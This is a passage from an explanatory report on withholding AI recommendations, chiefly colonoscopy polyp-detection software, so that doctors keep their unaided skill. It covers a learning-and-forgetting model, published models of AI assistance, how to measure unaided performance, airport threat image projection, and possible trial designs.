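For polyp software, a missed growth matters about as much whether or not the software has failed, so K is the number of examinations that doctors have to do without it for every one they do with it. A rough estimate can use the 12.5-point gap from the Danish trial for doctors in constant practice. If the whole 6-point fall in Poland was lost skill that unaided practice would have prevented, the gap for doctors without practice is 18.5 points. With r still at 5, withholding is worthwhile only if K exceeds 18.5 / (5 × 6), or about 0.62. The software would have to be unavailable in about 62 examinations for every 100 in which it worked.

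Few hospitals are in that position, so on these assumptions a hospital whose polyp software rarely fails shouldn't withhold its recommendations at all. But this conclusion depends heavily on r. If people learned 50 times as fast as they forget, the threshold would fall to about 6 examinations per 100.

The rule tests whether a small amount of withholding is worthwhile. When K(r − 1) is greater than 1, each further increase in the rate brings less benefit than the one before, so if a small amount isn't worthwhile, a larger amount isn't either. When people learn slowly, a large amount can be worthwhile even if a small amount is useless. At r = 2 and K = 0.6, for example, the left side of the rule is only 0.24, yet the loss is lowest when people always work unaided.

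### Why the answer is so sensitive

The table shows the best withholding rate for different values of r and K, with the three accuracy figures unchanged.

| | K = 0.2 | K = 0.4 | K = 0.6 | K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| r = 5 | 0% | 18% | 41% | 72% |
| r = 10 | 6% | 19% | 28% | 42% |
| r = 50 | 7% | 11% | 14% | 19% |

When people learn fast compared with how they forget, a little practice gives them most of the available skill, so the best withholding rate stays modest even if failures are very harmful. When they learn slowly, the hospital does better to withhold always or never than to choose a rate in between. At r = 2 and a 20% rate, for example, people work unaided in a fifth of cases with only a third of the attainable skill, so the expected loss in each of those cases is high. The better choice between always and never changes at K = 0.5, so a small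 error in estimating K near that value could lead the hospital to the wrong one.

The best rate depends just as much on the accuracy figures. With r = 5 and K = 0.5, it is 31% if practised people are right 80% of the time, but it falls to 7% if they are right 75% of the time and rises to 100% if they are right 85% of the time. To set the rate, a hospital would therefore have to know the benefit of practice to within a few percentage points. The confidence interval for the Polish fall alone spans about nine points, and nobody knows how much of that fall was lost skill. If better AI raised assisted accuracy from 90% to 95%, the best rate would halve, from 31% to about 15%, because each unaided case would give up more accuracy.

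The best rate moves so much partly because the loss hardly changes near it. With r = 5 and K = 0.5, the loss per 100 cases is as follows:

| Withholding rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 31% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per 100 cases | 20.0 | 18.7 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Because the curve is so flat, a slight change in the inputs can move its lowest point a long way, but a hospital that withholds 20% or 50% of recommendations instead of 31% loses very little.

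A moderate rate also offers some protection against a wrong guess about K. If the hospital withheld 20% of recommendations and K turned out to be 1, the loss would be 32.7, compared with 29.7 at the best rate and 40.0 with no withholding. If K turned out to be 0.2, the loss would be 9.6 instead of 8.0. This protection depends on people learning quickly. At r = 2 and K = 0.5, a 20% rate gives a loss of 21.3, which is worse than the 20.0 at either extreme.

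### What the model leaves out

The model does not account for when recommendations are withheld. A doctor who works unaided every Friday and one who works unaided for ten weeks and then has the software for the rest of the year both have a withholding rate of roughly 20%, so the formula gives them the same skill. In reality, the second doctor might have forgotten a good deal by the end of the year. The Delft results also don't fit the formula well. People there seemed to lose some skill quickly and then keep the rest, but in the model, skill without practice keeps fading until it reaches zero.

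Workers get practice when the AI fails. Singh and colleagues include this in their model of firms, where the AI's reliability determines both how often workers need their skill and how often they use it. Doctors who spend every Friday at a clinic without the software already do a fifth of their work unaided. By the formula, they have more than half of the attainable skill before the hospital withholds anything, so extra unaided cases would help them less than the model implies. The people who most need scheduled practice may therefore be those whose AI almost never fails. They also have the lowest K, unless an error during one of those rare failures is disastrous.

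In the model, aided cases only reduce skill, although the senior patent lawyers seem to have improved by working with AI. The model also counts unaided cases the same with or without feedback, though those without it probably teach much less. A hospital might raise r by reviewing missed polyps with its doctors, and so get more skill from fewer unaided examinations.

People also differ in how well they retain a skill. In the Delft experiment, some participants were as good after six months as they had been at the end of training, while one was still considerably worse than before the break after 25 further runs. According to the table, at K = 0.6, a person with an r of 10 should work unaided in 28% of cases and a person with an r of 2 in all of them. A single rate would be wrong for at least one of them, and averaging their learning speeds would hide the difference.

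Finally, the model describes only the long-run level of skill. An experienced doctor starts out highly skilled and may retire before losing much of that skill. A lost skill may also be quick to recover. In two of the three Delft groups, people relearned the task faster than they had first learned it. If a hospital knew months ahead that it would lose its software, it could let skills fade and retrain its doctors shortly before, but this would not help if the software failed during an examination.

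### Two published models

Published models of AI assistance make different assumptions and reach different conclusions. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, examine when an AI should withhold advice so that people keep paying attention to it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, examine how people's skill changes when they decide how much work to give the AI.

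| | Illustrative model above | Steyvers and Mayer | Huang and Vishnoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes over time | Unaided skill | Attention to the AI's advice | Unaided skill and reliance on the AI |
| Who decides when the AI helps | The organisation, at a fixed rate | The software, case by case | The person, by comparing results |
| Can the AI be wrong? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Best withholding rate | Anything from 0% to 100% | Usually about 50%, sometimes 0% | Not calculated |

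Steyvers and Mayer simulate a person who faces familiar and unfamiliar situations. By default, the person is always right alone in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The AI's advice is always correct, but the person doesn't always follow it. Each time the advice is unnecessary, the chance that the person will follow it next time falls by 30% of its current value, so two unnecessary pieces of advice reduce it from 100% to 49%. The chance rises again after advice prevents an error or the person makes a mistake.

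The software can't measure the person's attentiveness directly, so it estimates it from their right and wrong decisions. It then plans several steps ahead to determine whether to give a recommendation. In a run of 100 decisions, people were right 91% of the time with this policy, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In a wider set of simulations with the same default settings, the policy's advantage over constant advice was smaller (86.6% against 83.6%).

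The policy withheld advice about half the time in most simulations because it did so in familiar situations, and Steyvers and Mayer had made those about half of all situations, so this isn't evidence for a 50% rate. A small change in accuracy can also change the result sharply. When they lowered accuracy in familiar situations from 90% to 80%, the best policy went from withholding advice half the time to never withholding it.

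Steyvers and Mayer propose withholding recommendations to protect people's attention, not to give them practice. In their model a person's skill never changes, so an unaided case teaches nothing. To protect attention, the software should withhold its recommendation when the person already knows what to do, whereas the chess experiment suggested that people learn most from positions that are hard but manageable. A hospital couldn't serve both aims with the same cases. Steyvers and Mayer also had no data on real people to check how attention rises and falls. The personal-finance experiment described earlier only partly supports their idea, because gaps in the advice increased willingness to follow it only among people who rated their own skill highly.

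Huang and Vishnoi study a person who does many similar tasks and delegates a share of them to an AI. The person learns from doing tasks alone and forgets while delegating. If the delegated share stays fixed, skill settles at a single level, given by the same formula as in the illustrative model. In Huang and Vishnoi's default example, people forget twice as fast as they learn, so r is 0.5. A 20% withholding rate would then preserve only 11% of the attainable skill, compared with 56% when r is 5. At r = 0.5, the best withholding rate in the illustrative model jumps from 0% to 100% once K passes 0.5.

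The paper's main result is that people who adjust how much they delegate eventually either give up the AI and reach full skill or delegate everything and lose their skill. They delegate more when the AI does better than they do, so they practice less and become less skilled, which gives them a stronger reason to delegate.

In the model, where skill runs from 0 to 1, a small difference at the start can decide whether a person ends up with full skill or none. Suppose the person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5. In the default example, the person ends up with no skill if they begin by delegating slightly more than a third of the tasks, and with full skill if they begin slightly below a third. If both had a skill of 0.8, the threshold would be 11%. For a person at any given skill level, a better AI makes losing all skill more likely. It can also lengthen the period in which delegating seems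 to help, so an organisation that looks only at current results may notice the problem later.

A fixed schedule removes this trap, because the person can no longer respond to good results by delegating more. This gives hospitals a reason to set the rate themselves. The trap also fits the behavior of the chess players who pressed their help button more and more. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which there is only one long-run outcome if people keep enough practice during AI-assisted work. Neither model shows how much practice would be enough in a real job.

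The prediction of two extremes depends on strong assumptions. Huang and Vishnoi assume that anyone who always works alone eventually reaches perfect skill and so overtakes any imperfect AI. This assumption guarantees that people who use AI end up doing worse than people who never had it. In jobs where the AI is better than the best human, people would never see themselves outperform it, so they would have no reason to give it up. Huang and Vishnoi also treat a task as either done alone or handed over completely, whereas a doctor still has to judge each mark on the screen. When they allowed people to learn from the AI's work, those who delegated everything kept some skill, but the two separate outcomes remained.

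More AI use can be a reasonable choice even if it lowers people's skill. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more assistance always reduces long-run skill because people put in less effort. Their output falls only if the lost skill outweighs what the AI adds and people forget fast enough. So if a hospital finds deskilling among its doctors, that alone doesn't show that it should withhold recommendations.

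Huang and Vishnoi explain how researchers could use records of which tasks people delegate and which they do alone to estimate how quickly those people learn and forget. So far they have tried the method only on synthetic data.

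## How can an organisation tell whether its schedule works?

A hospital that withholds its polyp software during some examinations can start measuring the effect at once, because each unaided examination shows how well the doctor works alone. But the results will be misleading if staff choose which patients are examined without the software, and one doctor's results are mostly noise.

### Why chance should pick the cases

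If the hospital picks the unaided patients at random, they differ from the other patients only by chance, so the difference in detection between the two groups fairly measures what the AI adds. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an early field experiment of this kind in an American court. A judge received risk scores and a bail recommendation for a random selection of defendants, and decided the other cases without them. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), points out that the experiment had no cases in which the algorithm decided alone, which makes the algorithm harder to evaluate. A hospital can get some of this missing evidence by running its software on recordings of the unaided examinations.

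Staff who choose the cases will tend to keep the AI for those where they want it most. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem with 57 experienced programmers. The programmers submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use it, and one finished none of those tasks. METR concluded that its data probably understated how much AI speeds up programming. A hospital should therefore make the random choice after the patient is on a doctor's list, and count every patient it chose, even if the doctor switched the software back on.

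Biased selection can also look like deskilling. In the Danish trial, staff without the software found an adenoma in roughly 58% of patients who had a positive screening test and 40% of the others. If half of the patients a hospital examined without the software had a positive test one year and a quarter did the next, its unaided detection rate would fall from 49% to 44.5% without any doctor losing skill.

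The hospital can still protect some patients more than others, as long as it sets each group's chance of going without the software in advance. For example, it could withhold the software from 10% of high-risk patients and 30% of the rest. In its analysis, the hospital can then count each unaided high-risk patient as ten patients and each other unaided patient as about three. If it never withholds the software from high-risk patients, it learns nothing about how doctors manage them alone.

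Random choice makes comparisons fair within a period, but not between periods. If younger patients start coming, unaided detection will fall even if the doctors' skill stays the same. Aided detection should fall too, so the hospital can check whether unaided detection has fallen more. This check isn't perfect, because doctors who lose skill may also do worse with the software on, and a software update can change the aided results.

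### When people know the AI is off

Doctors have to know that the software is off, and this may change how they work. Some may search harder because they feel observed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people found more targets when a camera was filming them. Others may search less carefully, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect of the Polish doctors. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Yuichi Mori said the Polish results raise a question about earlier randomised trials. If doctors who alternate between aided and unaided cases do worse than usual on the unaided ones, a trial that compares the two will exaggerate the software's benefit.

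The withholding rate could also affect the measurement. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge who takes advice more seriously when more cases include it. Suppose that following the advice every time would raise the share of defendants who must pay cash bail by 20 percentage points. When the judge and the advice disagree, the judge follows it 80% of the time if every case includes advice, but 60% of the time if half of them do. An experiment that withholds half the advice would then measure an effect of 12 points, although the effect of always giving advice is 16. The experiment can instead overestimate the effect if the judge tires of frequent warnings and starts to ignore them.

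Raji and Liu simulated such judges using data from the court experiment. Changing how the advice was divided among the judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for one group of defendants. The model determined how these judges behaved, so the simulation shows only that the problem is possible. The original researchers had found no sign that one case affected another, but Raji and Liu argue that the original test couldn't have detected this effect because it reshuffled the order of the cases without changing the share that came with advice.

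A hospital that withholds 20% of AI recommendations learns how its doctors perform unaided under that schedule. They might perform differently if the software failed for a month, or if they had never practised without it. To find out how the rate affects performance, researchers have to assign different rates to different doctors.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether unaided detection has fallen from 28% to 22%, about the size of the Polish fall. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each period is

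n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If the rates are 0.28 and 0.22, n is about 810.

At a withholding rate of 20%, a doctor who does 400 colonoscopies a year does 80 of them without AI. That doctor would need ten years to complete the first period and another ten for the second.

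Ten such doctors together do 800 unaided examinations a year, so a hospital that pools their results needs about a year of data for each period. But pooled results show only the average, so a 12-point fall for half the doctors and no change for the rest would look the same as a 6-point fall for everyone. Each doctor's share of the cases should also be similar in both periods, because a change in who does the work can shift the average, as it did among the Norwegian trainees.

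The hospital could also count adenomas instead of recording only whether the doctor found any. A British trial, *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*, used the average number of adenomas per procedure as its main measure. If adenomas were scattered among patients at random, counting them would reduce the number of cases needed from 810 to about 710. The reduction is larger where adenomas are common. Detecting a fall from 68% to 60% would take about 320 cases instead of 560. In practice some patients have many adenomas, which makes the counts more variable and can make the reduction smaller.

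Test cases with known answers show a doctor's skill much more clearly than live examinations, because most live patients have no adenoma to find. If 35% of patients have one, a doctor who finds an adenoma in 28% of all patients detects 80% of those who have one, and a doctor who finds one in 22% detects 63%. The gap between the two doctors is 6 percentage points across all patients but 17 among those with an adenoma, so it is much easier to see in recordings that all contain one.

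| What the hospital compares | Cases needed in each period | What this means for one doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Live patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma | 810 | 10 years at 80 a year |
| Adenomas counted in live patients | 710 | 9 years at 80 a year |
| Recordings that all contain an adenoma | 105 | 18 hours of ten-minute recordings |
| Recordings of which 35% contain an adenoma | 300 | 50 hours of ten-minute recordings |

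Clips of one or two minutes would make even the last option feasible. Doctors may remember the clips from the first period, so the hospital should use different ones in the second. It can make two sets and give half the doctors set A first and the other half set B, so that any difference in difficulty cancels out. Recordings don't test how well a doctor moves the camera, so the live results are still useful as a check.

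In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a similar trade-off in enforcing the EU's AI Act. An auditor can cheaply check that staff have had training, but only a test shows whether they catch errors, and good tests take money and expertise. They add that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, or whether to repeat them when new staff join or the AI is updated.

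### Fictional threats in real bags

Airports already test screeners during live work, using cases with known answers. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was an inserted picture. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the method.

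Airports typically insert a threat into 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The rate was 2.9% at the European airport they studied. They analysed 1.2 million inserted threats seen by 728 screeners over four years to find out how many a screener must see before their score is reliable. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance.

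In the first half-year, a screener's score needed 93 inserted threats to reach a reliability of 0.7. In the last half-year, it needed 189, because most screeners were finding nearly all the threats and their scores had become hard to tell apart. Averaged over the four years, a reliability of 0.8 took 214 threats and 0.9 took 481. Textbooks recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, as it often does here, since EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

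The scores reflect real ability. The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who scored better on fictional threats also did better on the real items, but scores on the fictional threats were higher overall. Some inserted pictures look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognise those they have seen before. A hospital's test results will probably also be more accurate for comparing doctors, or for tracking changes in a group, than for estimating how many polyps doctors miss in live work.

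Inserted threats may also improve detection. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so Becker and colleagues tested whether adding targets would help 102 students find a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of these when the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays, and there was little sign that practice on one helped with the other. If this also applies to polyps, a test set made up mostly of obvious growths will do little to help doctors find flat ones.

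The evidence from airports is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that detection rose at airports that adopted the method, compared with those that hadn't. But US performance data are secret, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect.

A mammography clinic could easily copy the method by adding mammograms with known cancers to a radiologist's queue, telling the radiologist that the AI is off, and revealing each test case after the radiologist has answered. This would be harder in a live colonoscopy, where a doctor might steer towards a polyp that isn't there.

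### Letting results set the rate

A hospital that measures unaided performance could use the results to adjust the schedule. For example, it could review each doctor every six months, raising the withholding rate by 10 percentage points if the doctor found adenomas in fewer than 22% of patients examined without AI, and lowering it by 5 points if the figure was at least 28%. This would give more practice to doctors who are losing their skill and reduce the number of unaided examinations for those who keep it.

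Six months at a 20% withholding rate produces only 40 unaided cases per doctor. A doctor whose true rate stays at 28% has a 17% chance of scoring below 22% in any one review. If the hospital kept withholding at 20%, it would have an 85% chance of wrongly flagging such a doctor at least once in ten reviews. It would also miss real losses, because a doctor whose true rate has dropped to 22% has only a 47% chance of scoring below 22%.

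The rule would still seem to work. A doctor who has had an unlucky half-year will probably do better in the next one because of regression to the mean, and the hospital may credit the improvement to the extra practice.

To avoid reacting to chance variation, the hospital can adjust each doctor's result towards the group average before acting on it. Suppose doctors' true detection rates typically differ from the average by about 5 points, and chance adds an error of about 7 points to a half-year's result. The reliability of that result is then only about 0.33, so a doctor who scores 9 points below average is probably about 3 points below. The hospital could also use pooled results to set one withholding rate for the whole department, or base changes to individual doctors' rates on test recordings.

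The schedule also needs a minimum rate of unaided work. At 5%, a doctor does only 20 unaided examinations a year, so the hospital would have little chance of noticing a later decline in skill.

Another drawback of raising the rate is that the doctors who do worst alone would see more patients without AI. Becker and colleagues report that US airport screeners whose monthly scores fall below the standard must attend remedial training. Doctors with poor results could similarly get extra practice on recordings, which would be safer than seeing more patients without AI.

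### A trial that could calibrate the rate

To find out how often to withhold recommendations, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to different rates and follow them for at least a year. They should vary the amount of unaided practice separately from its spacing, which was not possible in the flight-planning experiment. He, Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with 336 medical students diagnosing lung cancer. They varied AI in training separately from AI in practice, and students who had AI in both were the most accurate.

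A trial of polyp software could look like this:

| Withholding rate | Doctors | Unaided patients spread through the year | Unaided patients grouped into blocks of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | – | – |
| 10% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 100% | 40 | – | – |

The doctors at 100% withholding never get the software, so their results show how much performance would have changed without it. The Polish and Norwegian studies could not establish this.

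All the doctors would take an unaided test on recordings before the trial and every three months during it. If changes in their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, researchers need about 40 doctors at each rate, or 200 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two rates. The spacing comparison uses 120 of these doctors, 60 in each group, and could detect a difference of about 4 points.

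The blocks should start on different dates for different doctors. Some would then take a test just after a block and others months later, which would show how fast the benefit fades. The tests also give doctors practice, as the return visits did in the Delft experiment, so they could hide a decline among doctors who otherwise always have the software. Researchers could check for this by giving some doctors only the first and last tests.

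Test scores alone can't determine the best rate, because they don't measure what happens to patients. If each doctor does 400 colonoscopies a year, the trial would include 27,200 unaided examinations annually. With the 8-point gap from the review of 44 trials, doctors would find adenomas in about 2,200 fewer patients a year than if everyone had the software. Most of those adenomas would be tiny, but researchers would have to count the misses, record their size and agree in advance when to stop the trial. Reviewing the recordings with the software would reveal many of the misses. If the doctors see those results, the trial tests withholding combined with feedback, so every group should get the same kind of review.

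Nearly 1,300 of the 2,200 would be patients of doctors who never get the software. A hospital system that is installing it in stages could reduce this harm by choosing at random which doctors get it last, because those doctors' patients would receive the care they would have had anyway.

The trial wouldn't need to find the exact best rate, because in the illustrative model a wide range of rates around it did almost equally well. It would be useful just to learn whether withholding 10% of recommendations preserves most of the skill that withholding 40% does.

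### Randomising every case

Researchers who develop health apps often randomise individual decisions as well as people. *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) proposed the micro-randomised trial, in which the same person may be randomised hundreds or thousands of times. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes one called HeartSteps. Five times a day for 42 days, an app had a 60% chance of suggesting some physical activity. The researchers counted the person's steps in the 30 minutes after each decision. With 210 decisions per person, they could ask whether suggestions worked on average, whether the effect wore off, and whether it depended on weather or place.

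A hospital that draws lots to decide whether to withhold the software's recommendation for each patient is already running a simple randomised trial. Ten doctors with 4,000 patients a year and a 20% withholding rate could estimate how much the software improves their detection to within about 4 percentage points. They could also estimate, less precisely, which patients are worst affected when the software is off, or whether doctors search differently in the examination after an unaided one.

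But drawing lots for each patient can't show how the rate affects skill, because a doctor's skill after a year depends on all the draws together. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing among such designs, recommends micro-randomised trials for short-term effects and other designs for effects over weeks or months. Even the short-term effect can depend on the schedule. Qian and colleagues note that a suggestion may work differently for someone who gets four a day than for someone who gets one every other day.

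The two approaches can be combined. *Design of Experiments with Sequential Randomizations on Multiple Timescales* (Nahum-Shani, 2023) describes hybrid trials that randomise some things monthly and others daily. Qian and colleagues give the example of BariFit, a 120-day trial of support for people after weight-loss surgery. The trial randomised each person once, at the start, to have or not have occasional days without a step goal, and randomised several times a day whether to send an activity suggestion. In a withholding trial, researchers would likewise randomly assign each doctor a withholding rate once, and software would then use that rate to decide at random whether to withhold the recommendation for each patient. For doctors whose unaided work comes in blocks, the software would randomly select weeks instead of patients.

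No registered trial seems to compare several withholding rates in this way. One plans to train colonoscopy beginners either with or without detection software, and accepts only trainees with at least a year of training left. Because it compares only withholding rates of 0% and 100%, it could show whether constant help harms or speeds up learning, but not whether switching the software off for one patient in five would make a difference.
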